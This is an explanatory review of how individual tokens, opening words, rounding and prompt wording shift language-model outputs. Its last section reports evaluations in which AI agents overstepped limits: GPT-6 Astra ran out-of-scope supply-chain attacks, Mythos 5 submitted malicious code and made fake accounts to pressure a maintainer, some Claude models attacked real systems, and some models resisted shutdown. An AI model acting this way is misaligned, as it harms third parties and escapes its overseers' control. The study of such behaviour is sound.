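Bigelow and colleagues also show how to get such curves with less sampling. Their program looks for jumps in a small sample, then averages neighbouring positions between the jumps, where the true distribution hardly changes. With 30 continuations at every fourth token, this works about as well as a sample 3.3 times as large without averaging. At the largest forks, though, it did marginally worse than the raw data. Testing only every 16th token also failed there, because a fork can appear and disappear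 between two measurements. All the questions were multiple choice, so this work doesn't fill the gap on open-ended text.

### Uncertain tokens and forking tokens

Resampling is expensive, so researchers would like to recognise forks from the next-token distribution alone. An obvious candidate is its *entropy*, which measures how uncertain the next token is:

$$H_t=-\sum_j p_{t,j}\ln p_{t,j}$$

The entropy of a next-token prediction is zero when one token is certain and 0.69 nats when two are equally likely. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, computed the entropy for more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote while solving competition problems in mathematics. Just over half had entropy below 0.01, and only 20% exceeded 0.672, roughly the entropy of an even choice between two tokens. The most uncertain tokens were often words that start a new step, such as "wait",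 "however", "thus" and "suppose". The most certain were word endings, fragments of code and pieces of formulas.

Wang and colleagues then applied this to *reinforcement learning* with checkable answers, in which the model attempts problems, a program marks the results, and an algorithm makes the tokens of successful attempts more probable. This training normally uses every token of an attempt. When the researchers trained on only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 11.0 points higher on the AIME 2025 competition than with normal training, and the 14-billion-parameter model scored 4.8 points higher. The 8-billion-parameter model did about as well as with normal training. Training on only the other 80% gave much worse results. Of the 20% of positions with the highest entropy, 86.7% were the same before and after reinforcement learning.

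Wang and colleagues call these high-entropy tokens forking tokens, but never resampled from them to see whether the answer changed. They tested the tokens directly by varying the temperature. Lowering it at the uncertain tokens hurt scores more than lowering it at the rest, and raising it at the rest could produce nonsense. This suggests that variety at uncertain tokens is useful, but it doesn't show that any one of them decides the answer. Entropy is high when a model gives "so" and "thus" similar probabilities, even though both words may lead to the same result. The gains from training are also ambiguous, because training has little to adjust at a token that was already almost certain.

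The two definitions are still related, because Bigelow and colleagues considered only alternatives with a probability of at least 5%, and any position with such an alternative has an entropy of at least 0.2. If other texts resemble the ones from Qwen3-8B, more than half of all tokens have too little entropy to be forks by their definition. Forks are a small minority of the rest. A 200-token answer would have about 40 high-entropy tokens, but most answers in the 2024 study had no change point. Checking entropy is a good way to narrow the search, but finding the forks still requires resampling.

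Some forks involve very common words, as with the bracket in "weekly consumption". Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, offer a possible reason. They found that the last layer of a language model contains a single direction that encodes how common each token is in ordinary text. The prediction then splits into two factors:

$$p(w\mid\text{context})\propto p_{\text{common}}(w)^{s}\times L(w)$$

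Here $p_{\text{common}}(w)$ is the token's overall frequency, $L(w)$ is the support it gets from the context, and the exponent $s$ sets how heavily frequency counts. The exponent is large when the context gives few clues and shrinks as clues accumulate. To use made-up numbers, suppose a comma is 1,000 times as common as the word "invited". Lowering $s$ from 0.3 to 0.2 then halves the odds of a comma relative to "invited".

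Their example is a word problem about sharing cookies at a party. After "There are 4 friends", Llama-3.2-3B wrote a comma, then divided the cookies among the four friends and left out the host, which gave 18 cookies each. The word "invited" had a probability of 16%, lower than the comma or "and". When the researchers reduced $s$ by about a third, "invited" became the most likely next word, and the model counted the host and reached the correct answer, 15. The comma wasn't an error in itself, but "invited" would have implied a host.

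Across 1,536 such problems, the same adjustment cut the model's errors by 14%, raising its accuracy from 87.7% to about 89.5%. This was the best of several settings tried on the same problems, so it probably overstates the gain a little. Nine models all improved at their best setting, but only two by a statistically significant amount. Liu and colleagues give more examples like the cookie one but don't count how many forks occur at common words, so the mechanism is plausible but its importance is unknown.

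### Whether the model has already settled on an answer

Bigelow and colleagues suggested that forks in unexpected places would be a sign that models don't plan what they say. The outcome distribution can't settle whether models plan, because it shows only how often each final answer occurs. In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) looked inside the network for more direct evidence.

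In one of their example questions, a book sells for 27.50 at a 10% profit, so it cost 25.00, and selling it for 25.75 would give a 3% profit. Llama-3.2-3B worked out the cost correctly but then wrote, at token 114, that it would calculate the *loss*. Its likely answer shifted abruptly from "3% profit" to "3% loss". The researchers also used activation steering to push the model towards "3% profit", starting at different points in the answer. Steering worked fairly well up to token 114 and almost never afterwards. Across all positions, its success correlated moderately (0.57) with the probability that the model would have answered "3% profit" without steering. This is roughly what one would expect from the S-shaped curve that converts log-odds to probability.

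In a further experiment, Zur and colleagues predicted the outcome distribution from Llama's hidden state at each token, using a linear formula fitted to the data. The error was 0.11, where zero is a perfect prediction. When they gave the same text to another model, Gemma-2-2B, and predicted Llama's outcomes from Gemma's hidden state, the error was 0.19. Always predicting the most common answer gave an error of 0.85. Most of the information that predicts the outcome is therefore in the text, available to any capable model, but Llama's hidden state contains some additional information about it.

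The experiment covered only ten questions, and Gemma is the smaller model, which may account for part of the difference. The researchers tested the formula on held-out tokens from the same answers it was fitted to. Neighbouring tokens have nearly the same outcome distribution, so the test was easy. The result also shows less than the paper's title might suggest, because a hidden state from which one can read "60% Robin Tunney, 40% Mia Sara" represents the odds at that point but contains no information about which name the random draw will pick.

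Stronger evidence of planning comes from poetry. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that when Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet, features representing possible rhyme words, such as "rabbit", were already active at the end of the first line. When they suppressed the feature for one rhyme, the model wrote a second line that led to a different one. This shows that the early activity shaped the second line and was not just a by-product of reading the first.

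A model can plan in this way and its runs can still fork. Its internal state at any point is computed from the text so far, so two runs with the same text have the same plan (apart from rounding), even if one goes on to write "Mia" and the other "Robin". A plan can make the words leading up to the rhyme more predictable, so that most of them don't affect the outcome. The outcome would then be decided earlier, by whatever made "rabbit" the most likely rhyme.

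A plan might also help a model recover from an accidental word. If the state at the end of the first line favours "rabbit", the model can still use that state through attention when it writes later tokens, even after an odd word. One could test this by forcing an unlikely word into the middle of the second line and counting how often the line still ends with the planned rhyme. This would be a direct version of the "hole" and "hotel" comparison between models and people. The experiments on final answers are similar, but a rhyme is a few words away and a final answer can be hundreds of words away, so results for one may not apply to the other.

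### Different texts without random draws

Runs can also fork under greedy decoding, which involves no random sampling. Thinking Machines used it to generate a Feynman biography 1,000 times and got 80 different versions, the most common of which appeared in only 78 runs. Differences in rounding alone produced this variation.

The order of addition matters because computers round their results. If a computer keeps only three significant digits, it stores 1,004 as 1,000, so adding 4 to 1,000 twice still gives 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and then stores 1,008 as 1,010. Real chips keep more digits but do billions of such additions for each token.

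A user's answer can depend on how busy the server is, because the number of requests in a batch can change the order of these additions. When the batch is large, each processor core can compute whole sums by itself, but when it is small, some cores would be idle, so the software splits a sum among several of them and then adds up the parts. Many engineers instead attributed the variation to chips doing the additions in parallel and finishing in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines showed that this isn't the cause by repeating the same multiplication of two large tables of numbers 1,000 times on one chip and getting identical results down to the last digit. The calculations that a model runs to produce text are repeatable in this sense, provided that everything the server processes is the same each time.

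To keep the order of additions the same at any batch size, Thinking Machines had to rewrite three operations: matrix multiplication, attention, and the normalisation that keeps the network's numbers in a standard range. Attention is the hardest of the three. Standard software might divide a sum over 1,000 earlier tokens into four parts of 250, but use a different number of parts when the server is busier. The repaired version always uses parts of 256, here three full ones and one of 232, however many cores are free. It is also slower. A job of 1,000 short texts took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with a first version of the repair and 42 with an improved one.

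Small differences have more time to affect the text when a model reasons at length. Yuan and colleagues, whose work on hardware and accuracy was described earlier, also found that the length of a reasoning model's response could differ by up to about 9,000 tokens. A response that much longer must contain different steps, though it may still reach the same answer.

### The comparison with chaos

Tiny rounding differences that produce different texts invite a comparison with the weather. In a *chaotic* system, the rules are fixed, but any small difference between two starting states grows exponentially until prediction fails. The rate of growth is the *Lyapunov exponent* $\lambda$:

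$$\delta(t)\approx\delta(0)\,e^{\lambda t}$$

Here $\delta(t)$ is the distance between the two states at time $t$. If $\lambda$ were 0.1 per token, the distance would double about every 7 tokens and grow a thousandfold in about 69. If $\lambda$ is negative, the distance shrinks toward zero.

Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, tried to measure this in a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. They used greedy decoding and made random changes to the vectors that represent the prompt, much smaller than the change from one word to another. They tracked the distance between the hidden states of the original and altered runs. Typically, the two runs produced the same tokens at first, and the distance sometimes shrank, which gave a negative exponent. When the tokens eventually differed, the distance jumped. About 10% of pairs behaved differently. Exponential curves fitted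 the data poorly, so Jaca and colleagues instead measured the number of tokens before the runs first differed.

The runs part suddenly at the step that turns probabilities into a token. Suppose the top two logits are 5.00 and 4.00, and the altered prompt narrows the gap between them by 0.01. Greedy decoding picks the same token in both runs, so the next step gets the same new input. The difference survives only in the vectors for earlier tokens, which the network can still attend to. This can continue for a hundred tokens, until the top two logits are nearly tied, say at 4.005 and 4.000, and the same change of 0.01 reverses their order. One run now contains a different word, and the runs differ as much as if a person had typed that word, however small the original change was.

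In a chaotic system such as the weather, making the initial difference a thousand times smaller only delays the divergence by a fixed time. In greedy decoding, a smaller difference can change the chosen token only where the top two candidates are closer in probability, and a text of a given length has a limited number of such near-ties. Below some size, the difference has no effect on that text. So the text isn't chaotic in the strict sense, though a user who can't see the near-ties may find it just as hard to predict.

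Jaca and colleagues also followed the changes from layer to layer within a single step. The changes grew quickly in the first layers, levelled off, and shrank again towards the last, where the network computes its next token. In Liu and Chu's experiments with reworded prompts, the distance kept growing to the last layer. Both results may be right, since the models were different and a reworded prompt is a much larger change. But the difference between them is another reason not to expect one exponent to describe how sensitive language models are.

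Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, reviews about 200 papers on such comparisons and points out a further limit. As a model writes, its state is the whole text so far, which grows with each token and so never returns to an earlier state. Much of chaos theory concerns systems that keep moving within a fixed space, so its theorems don't automatically apply to language models.

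Farid's own experiments on generated text concern loops, the opposite of chaos. At low temperatures, small models such as GPT-2 often repeat a phrase again and again. The model leaves the loop only if it draws a different token, and the chance of this in one round is roughly proportional to $e^{-\Delta/T}$, where $T$ is the temperature and $\Delta$ is the gap between the logits of the repeated token and its best competitor. With a gap of 3, the factor is 0.05 at a temperature of 1 and 0.0025 at 0.5. The gap widens with each repetition at first, then levels off. Nearly every small disturbance inside a loop disappears, so a model that is very sensitive at one point in a text can be almost impossible to divert at another.

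Another weakness of measuring sensitivity by the time until two runs first differ is that it treats every difference alike. Writing "Queens" instead of "New York City" counts as much as writing "Mia" instead of "Robin". By that measure the 80 biographies of Feynman had all diverged, but Thinking Machines didn't check whether any of them gave a different account of his life.

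## Experiments that fix the first token of the answer

A fork in the middle of an answer is hard to study systematically because another run might never reach it. The choice between "Mia" and "Robin", for example, arose at token 34 of one answer to one question. The first token is easier to study because it is always in the same place and takes only a few values. In *Beyond the Opening* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026), three small reasoning models solved school maths problems from the GSM8K set, and 92% to 97% of their solutions, depending on the model, began with "Okay", "Alright", "To" or "First". A researcher can start the answer with one of these words, let the model write the rest, and compare the results over hundreds of questions.

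The three models are distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, meaning their developers trained them to imitate that larger model's output. Two are built on Qwen, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and one on Llama, with 8 billion. They write their reasoning before the answer, so the first token here is the first token of the reasoning.

### Openings that go with long and short reasoning

Lin, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models*, noticed the pattern in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen version. They compared its shortest and longest responses to MATH-500, a set of harder maths problems. The 100 shortest averaged about 260 tokens and typically began with "To" or "First". The 100 longest averaged over 24,000 tokens and typically began with "Okay" or "Alright".

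Reasoning that begins with "Okay" might be longer only because the model uses that word on harder problems. To test this, Lin and colleagues forced the reasoning to begin with "To" on every question of four difficult tests in maths, science and programming. The reasoning became 5.4 times shorter in the 7-billion-parameter model and 3.3 times shorter in a 32-billion-parameter model. Liu and colleagues forced each of the four common openings on the same questions and found the same contrast, so the word affects the length and isn't only a sign of difficulty.

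The first token also changes the style of the reasoning. After "To" or "First", the models usually work straight through to the result, while after "Okay" they plan, check and reconsider. On a question that gives Djibo's age and asks for his sister's, the 7-billion-parameter model reasoned for 125 tokens after "First" and 1,030 after "Okay", mostly because it kept checking its result.

Neither word refers to length. Liu and colleagues suggest that models learn during training which expressions tend to occur in long texts. This fits the mixture account of how models continue a text. "Okay" would act much like a source marker for DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning, which the distilled models learned from, while "To" is a natural start for the short worked solutions common elsewhere. If so, the effect, seen here in three models with the same teacher, might be quite different in models with another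 training history.

### Changing the first word 200 tokens later

The opening could affect length simply by changing the next few sentences, which then set the course for the rest. Liu and colleagues tested this by taking reasoning that a model had already begun, replacing only its first token, and letting the model continue. In the strictest version, the next 199 tokens stayed exactly the same. The table shows how much reasoning followed those 200 tokens and how often the final answer was right:

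| Model | Test | New opening | Remaining tokens, before and after the swap | Accuracy, before and after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | GSM8K | "To" | 1,461 → 419 | 88.6% → 86.3% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | GSM8K | "To" | 1,019 → 483 | 94.8% → 93.7% |
| Llama, 8 billion | GSM8K | "To" | 1,348 → 683 | 89.0% → 86.6% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | MATH-500 | "Okay" | 266 → 2,260 | 62.8% → 70.9% |
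| Qwen, 7 billion | MATH-500 | "Okay" | 240 → 1,104 | 71.3% → 79.9% |
| Llama, 8 billion | MATH-500 | "Okay" | 278 → 1,992 | 53.4% → 66.8% |

In the first three rows, "To" replaced "Okay" or "Alright". In the last three, "Okay" replaced "To" or "First". Changing a word 200 tokens back that had no bearing on the problem could therefore cut the remaining reasoning by at least half or make it several times longer.

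In one GSM8K example, the model had to work out how many goldfish a shop owner sold. The original reasoning ran for another 659 tokens and went over the calculation several times. With "First" in place of "Okay", it ran for 224 tokens. Both versions gave the correct answer, 110.

The edited text is unnatural, and a model may behave oddly after odd text. The goldfish solution, for example, now begins "First, so I need to figure out", which hardly anyone would write. Liu and colleagues reply that the models still answered most questions correctly. The direction of the changes is stronger evidence against this objection. If strangeness alone were responsible, both kinds of swap would probably affect the length in the same way, but each moved it towards what is typical for the new word. Strangeness could still affect the size of the change, and swapping in an equally odd word with no link to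 length would help to measure that.

The first token has part of its effect by changing the text that comes right after it. On FOLIO, a test of logical reasoning, starting with "First" rather than "Okay" shortened the models' reasoning by 643 to 1,388 tokens, depending on the model, when they wrote freely. When the next 199 tokens stayed fixed, switching to "First" shortened it by 192 to 586 tokens, or about 30% to 42% as much. The rest of the effect presumably came from differences in that early text.

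According to the theory described earlier, an early token affects the rest of an answer mainly through the tokens that follow it. On FOLIO, this seems to explain most of the effect, but the opening also has a direct influence that doesn't depend on those later tokens. This direct influence is stronger than we would expect from an ideal mixture predictor. By token 200, phrases such as "let me read the problem again" are already good evidence of the long, careful style, so a single word at the start shouldn't outweigh them so easily.

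The effect also depends on the task. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the same swap to a short opening reduced the remaining reasoning by only 5% to 13%.

### How later tokens depend on the first

To find where the first token still affects a model's predictions, Liu and colleagues ran each model on two copies of a text that differed only in that token, "First" in one and "Okay" in the other. At every later position, they computed the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two next-token distributions. The 10% of positions with the highest divergence accounted for 69% to 82% of the total divergence. These positions were more common near the start but also occurred much later.

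Some concentration of the divergence was to be expected. At most positions in a piece of reasoning, the next token is almost certain regardless of the opening, so the divergence there must be close to zero. Liu and colleagues' interventions at the sensitive positions are more informative.

They first found that sensitive positions tended to put more attention on the first reasoning token, with correlations between 0.32 and 0.40. (This token comes after the prompt, so it is not the start-of-text marker that absorbs so much attention in many models.) Since attention weights are a poor guide to influence, they then blocked that attention wherever the divergence exceeded a threshold. They did this by setting the attention weight on the first reasoning token to zero in every layer, while still letting the model attend to all other tokens.

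On the two maths tests, this narrowed the difference in length between answers starting with "First" and those starting with "Okay" by 51% to 96%, although it affected fewer than a quarter of the positions and often fewer than a tenth. Blocking every third position, regardless of sensitivity, narrowed it less. So much of the effect persists because later tokens attend directly to the opening. Some of the difference usually remained, probably because other tokens also carry information about how the text began.

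Blocking sometimes affected one opening much more than the other. On FOLIO, blocking at the lowest threshold lengthened the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's "First" runs from 283 to 682 tokens but shortened its "Okay" runs only from 926 to 909. The model seems to reason at length by default on FOLIO and to reason less when it opens with "First". On HumanEval the results were mixed, and in two of the three models blocking every third position worked slightly better than targeted blocking.

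A second intervention kept the original opening, but at sensitive positions the program drew the next token from the distribution that the other opening would have given. On the maths tests, using the "Okay" distributions in texts that began with "First" made the reasoning 3.7 to 7.9 times as long. The reverse shortened it by 53% to 90%. Such large changes are unsurprising if the two distributions differ much at only a few positions, because swapping them there is almost the same as using the other distribution throughout, which should produce text of about the length the other opening gives. The result does confirm that the many small differences elsewhere matter little.

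### Unlikely openings and correct answers

Language models give some openings a much higher probability than others. In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, Kim and No (2026) tested whether the most probable opening is also the best, using chat models that solve maths problems without a separate reasoning stage. For each question, they ranked the possible first tokens by probability, forced the model to start with each of the top 20 in turn, and let it finish the answer.

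In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, the most likely first token had an average probability of 0.653, and the 20th most likely had about 0.000013, roughly 50,000 times lower. But accuracy was 87.69% when the answer began with the most likely token and 85.41% when it began with the 20th. For one question, the 19th and 20th tokens were "Convert" and "Initially", and both led naturally to the same correct answer as the two most likely tokens.

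The pattern held in nine combinations of model and test, where the gap in accuracy between the top and the 20th opening was never more than 6.3 percentage points. The largest gap was for Qwen3.6-27B, whose accuracy fell from 96.4% to 90.1%, so its error rate nearly tripled. The 31-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma 4 was 96.7% accurate with the top opening and 96.6% accurate with the 20th, even though it gave the top opening a probability of 99.5%.

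By contrast, the base version of the same Gemma model had a much weaker preference among openings, and its accuracy fell from 70% with the top opening to 55% with the 20th. Perhaps an odd first word can still lead a base model away from a worked solution, while a chat model has learned to solve the problem however it begins. Kim and No's figures don't show whether this explanation is right, though it would fit the mixture account.

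Kim and No also checked whether the opening changes the rest of the text. They deleted the first token of each solution, converted what remained into a vector that represents its meaning, and averaged the distances between all pairs of solutions to the same question:

$$D=\frac{2}{G(G-1)}\sum_{i<j}\bigl(1-\cos(e_i,e_j)\bigr)$$

Here $G$ is the number of solutions and $e_i$ is the vector for solution $i$. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, so $D$ is zero if all the solutions mean the same thing. Solutions whose openings were drawn with equal probability from the top 20 were more varied than ordinary samples, even when the opening was left out of the comparison. $D$ doesn't show how the solutions differ, and it might count differences in layout as well as differences in method.

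In these experiments, the first token can change a solution's length, style and method with little effect on correctness. This holds best on easy questions, which a model can solve in several ways and without much checking. When Lin and colleagues forced answers to begin with "To" on their four hard tests, the two models kept only 60% and 68% of their original accuracy. In the MATH-500 rows of the table above, "Okay" raised accuracy by 8 to 13 points. Even the small losses on GSM8K matter, since a fall from 88.6% to 86.3% means a fifth more wrong answers.

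The question sets the subject in each of these tests, so none of them could show a change of subject. The closest they come to a change of genre is a switch between prose and program code.

### Using other openings in training

Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) studied that switch in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* Training a model to reason is known to make it more likely to solve a problem on a single attempt (pass@1), but sometimes less likely to solve it at least once in many attempts (pass@k, where $k$ is the number of attempts). Suppose writing a program always solves a problem and reasoning in prose never does. A model that picks either approach with equal probability solves the problem at least once in eight attempts 99.6% of the time, while a model that always writes prose never solves it.

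Nguyen and colleagues trained models on GSM8K solutions, half in prose and half in Python. In one version of the data, each problem had only one kind of solution, and in the other, each had both. With one kind per problem, the models grew increasingly certain which kind to use for each new question, and their success over many attempts rose and then fell sharply. With both kinds, the choice stayed balanced and success fell only slightly. Both versions had the same total amounts of prose and code, so the difference came from how they paired solutions with problems.

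The models seem to have learned to choose an approach from accidental features of the question. They settle on it early, before anything they have written could show whether it will work. Nguyen and colleagues found that encouraging variety among the most common first tokens recovered part of the lost success without retraining, so the models could still use the other approaches.

Kim and No build this variety into reinforcement learning with checkable answers. They start from a version that scores each attempt relative to a group of attempts at the same problem:

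$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

$R_i$ is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one. If two of eight attempts are correct, each correct one scores about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and training makes the tokens of the correct attempts more likely. If all eight fail, which is less likely when the attempts vary, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

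The score also applies to every token of an attempt, including the opening. The most common opening appears in most successful attempts because it appears in most attempts, so training makes it even more common. Raising the temperature does little to bring in other openings. Even at a temperature of 2, the 20th-ranked opening of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has only a 1.4% chance of appearing in a group of eight attempts, and that temperature disrupts the rest of the solution.

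Kim and No's method, REFT, randomly picks four of the 20 most likely openings for each problem and divides the attempts equally among them. The model writes everything after the opening as usual. They trained three models with REFT and with the standard method, three times each. Average accuracy on four sets of competition problems was 3.1 to 5.1 points higher with REFT. Much of that gain came from small tests, including two with only 30 problems each. On MATH-500, which has 500 problems, the gains were between 0.8 and 1.4 points.

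Kim and No also tried making the same change elsewhere in the answer, using Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on GSM8K:

| Training method | Accuracy on a single attempt |
|---|---|
| Standard | 84.5% |
| Varied first token (REFT) | 86.3% |
| Varied second token | 85.3% |
| Varied token at the most uncertain of the first 64 positions | 85.4% |
| Temperature of 2 at the first token only | 85.6% |

This suggests that the first token is the best place to add variety, even though the model is usually more certain there than at the forking tokens later in an answer. But adding variety at the first token beat adding it at the second by only 13 of 1,319 questions, and Kim and No report repeated runs only for REFT and the standard method. Giving the first token no credit in the standard training left accuracy almost unchanged at 84.6%. The gain therefore comes from what the model learns after unusual openings,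 not just from a weaker preference for the usual ones.

### Set openings in multiple-choice tests

In the experiments on prompt wording, accuracy looked so unstable because of the mechanical scoring, which depends on the first token of the answer, usually a letter from "A" to "D". *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this scoring can go wrong. The model may start with another word, as in "I believe the answer is A". Or it may give "A" a high probability as the first word of a sentence, as in "A possible answer could be C", rather than as its choice.

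One remedy is to begin the answer for the model with a phrase such as "The correct option is:" and look at the next token. This raised the average accuracy of eight models across 14 tests by 1.8 to 25.9 points. Asking for only the letter in the prompt was less reliable. It helped some models greatly, but lowered Ministral-8B's score on the MMLU exam from 62.1% to 57.0%, while the set opening raised it to 63.9%. The set opening could also lower accuracy, as when Gemma-7B fell from 77.5% to 64.3% on a test of moral judgement.

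Most of the improvement probably comes from better measurement rather than any gain in the models' knowledge. On SciQ, a science test, Llama-3.1-8B's most likely first token was a valid letter for only 2.4% of questions without the set opening and for 100% with it. But when the scorer compared only the letters, accuracy rose only slightly, from 97.1% to 98.3%. Without the opening, the model usually ranked the right letter above the other letters, but its most likely first token was something else.

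The set opening also made the models better *calibrated*. When a well-calibrated model gives answers a probability of 80%, about 80% of them are right. On MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B's average gap between probability and accuracy fell from 0.21 to 0.13.

### Supplying the first token of a fact

When a model answers a factual question in a few words, the first token is often part of the answer, and correctness can depend heavily on it. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, compare this to a person who knows a name but can't say it until someone supplies the first sound. They gave models the first token of the correct answer and let them continue with greedy decoding. They tested 16 models on three sets of English trivia and search questions, and counted only answers of at least two tokens, because the first token of a one-token answer is the whole answer.

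The hint corrected between 22% and 49% of the errors the models made without it, and more than 40% for all but the three weakest models. Larger models made fewer errors, but the hint corrected about the same proportion of them. It also made some correct answers wrong. In Llama-3.1-70B, it corrected 47% of 3,058 wrong answers and changed 4% of the correct answers to wrong ones.

Other openings didn't help. A random first token lowered accuracy by 23 points on average. A plausible but wrong first token, taken from the model's own likely choices, lowered it by 7 to 15 points in the two Llama models tested. The phrase "Given the question, my answer is:", modelled on the one from the multiple-choice tests, changed accuracy by less than 1 point on each of the three sets. A generic opening helps in multiple choice because the problem there is getting the model to answer in the right form. Here the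 model already does that, and the phrase gives it no information about how the name begins.

The correct first token contains information about the answer, which complicates the comparison with memory. Someone asked which city hosted the 1900 Olympics might guess Paris from the letter "P" without knowing the answer. To separate guessing from recognition, Sok and colleagues paired questions with the same type of answer, such as two that ask for a city. Each question received its own correct start in one run and its partner's start in another. They used questions where the correct start wasn't among the model's likely choices, and compared starts to which the model gave about the same probability.

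Either start usually changed the answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the correct start changed it for 74% of the questions and the wrong start for 78%, so the model follows almost any plausible beginning. But the models continued the correct start with more confidence in 60% to 67% of cases, compared with the roughly 50% expected from guessing. They seem able to identify some correct answers that they wouldn't have begun on their own, although the preference is modest and many of the corrections could be educated guesses.

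Sok and colleagues let Llama-3.1-8B reason through each question 16 times without a hint. It reached the right answer at least once for 77% of the errors that the hint had corrected, compared with 59% of all its errors. This is further evidence that the model could already answer many of these questions without the hint, but had gone wrong at the start of its answer.

The hint can't directly improve a product because it requires knowing the answer. The researchers also had Llama-3.1-8B try 36 possible first characters and keep the continuation it scored highest, but this helped little more than an ordinary search over likely answers. The right answer was among the candidates for two-thirds of the questions, but the model usually still scored its own wrong start higher.

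The first tokens can also affect whether a model answers at all. Sok and colleagues cite 2025 work by Qi and others in which refusals by some chat models depended heavily on these tokens.

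## Wording effects in safety tests and in products

When a model works as an *agent*, running commands and sending messages to complete a task, researchers can measure its actions instead of its answers. They can vary the instructions and count how often the model attacks a computer, ignores a shutdown notice or leaves a problem out of its report. Companies also learn about such effects by accident, when they edit a line in a product's instructions and the product behaves differently in public.

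### Stating what is off limits

In September 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026), a test of an OpenAI model. The researchers gave the model difficult hacking exercises with a limited set of permitted targets. They checked whether it would try to attack other targets by slipping malicious code into software that other people use, which is called a *supply-chain attack*. They turned off the safeguards that normally block hacking. Other language models simulated the result of every command, so the attacks couldn't reach a real system.

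GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did.

The researchers also tried more explicit instructions, which told GPT-6 Astra that anything not specifically listed was out of scope. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* gives the counts: 26 completed attacks in 50 runs under the earlier instructions and 4 in 49 under the new ones. That is a fall from 52% to 8%. With samples of this size, the true fall is probably between 28 and 60 percentage points, so chance is not a plausible explanation. (The 52% is well above the overall rate of 29.2%, so this comparison probably used exercises in which attacks were more common than usual.)

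The total variation distance between the two outcome distributions is 0.44. By the same measure, switching CTRL's code from Wikipedia to Opinion changed the tone of its texts by about 0.10. The clearer rule cut the odds of an attack by a factor of about 12. An equally strong effect on rare behaviour can go unnoticed. If the attack rate had started at 1%, the same factor would have lowered it to about 0.08%, and 50 runs of each version would almost certainly have been too few to detect the difference.

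The new instructions settled a question that the old ones had left at least partly open, so they were not a paraphrase. The instructions in the incident that prompted the test had a similar gap. In July 2026, AISI ran a hacking exercise with live internet access so that agents could download tools. OpenAI reports that the task prompt identified the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope. Most of the internet was presumably on neither list. In the most serious case, according to AISI (2026), Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

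The model was right to respond to the added sentence, so it would be odd to call the fall from 52% to 8% excessive sensitivity to wording. The fault was that it so often needed the sentence, when a human security tester would know that permission to attack three simulated networks doesn't extend to a stranger's software. Misunderstanding was only part of the problem, since Souly and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra frequently reasoned about the scope of the exercise and attacked anyway.

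The wording of an automated reply may also have mattered. GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did, and received a reply telling it to use its best judgement. Help Net Security reports that it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Comparing this reply with a plain "no" and with no reply at all would show how much it contributed.

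### Notices of shutdown

Clarity is also an issue in tests of whether models accept being switched off. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) discusses an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, in which models answered a series of questions and used a command to get each new one. Partway through, the researchers told a model that the next time it used the command, it would call a script that shut it down. They counted the model as resisting if it still answered later questions. They concluded that some leading systems may resist shutdown in some situations, and that this resistance may be difficult to eliminate.

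Telling a model that a script will run is not quite the same as ordering it to let the script run. A model that is supposed to answer every question might treat the script as a technical obstacle, like a full disk. It might behave differently if someone told it to stop and explained why. We can therefore infer little about other wordings from a rate measured with one.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* accepts that the experiment suggests some systems resist in some situations, but argues that most of the results for twelve of the models could well count as evidence against widespread resistance. Its main question is whether future systems would resist even when resisting led to a catastrophe. For that question, tests are most informative when both the request and the reasons for it are clear.

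### Cues that a scenario is a test

A prompt can also change a model's behaviour by suggesting that nothing in the scenario is real. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own hacking exercises and found three incidents in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. The prompt told Claude that it had no internet access, but an error in the test environment had left a connection open, and the models at first took the real systems to be part of the exercise.

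The mixture account suggests how one false sentence could do this. If a model starts out almost certain that every system it can reach is simulated, a real company name or customer record looks like a realistic detail of the simulation. Only strong evidence can then outweigh the false sentence.

But the three models responded differently once such evidence appeared. Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised that it had reached real systems and kept attacking. Mythos 5 noted that it was on the live internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation after all. An internal research model concluded that the target was real and stopped, although Anthropic thought it had still gone too far. So, at least for Opus 4.7, a mistaken belief about the exercise can't explain the whole attack.

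These case reports show that models can do real damage after being told they are offline. They don't show how much that sentence contributed, because there were no matching runs without it. The three incidents also can't be turned into a rate of about 1 in 47,000, because the models probably couldn't reach the internet in most of the exercises.

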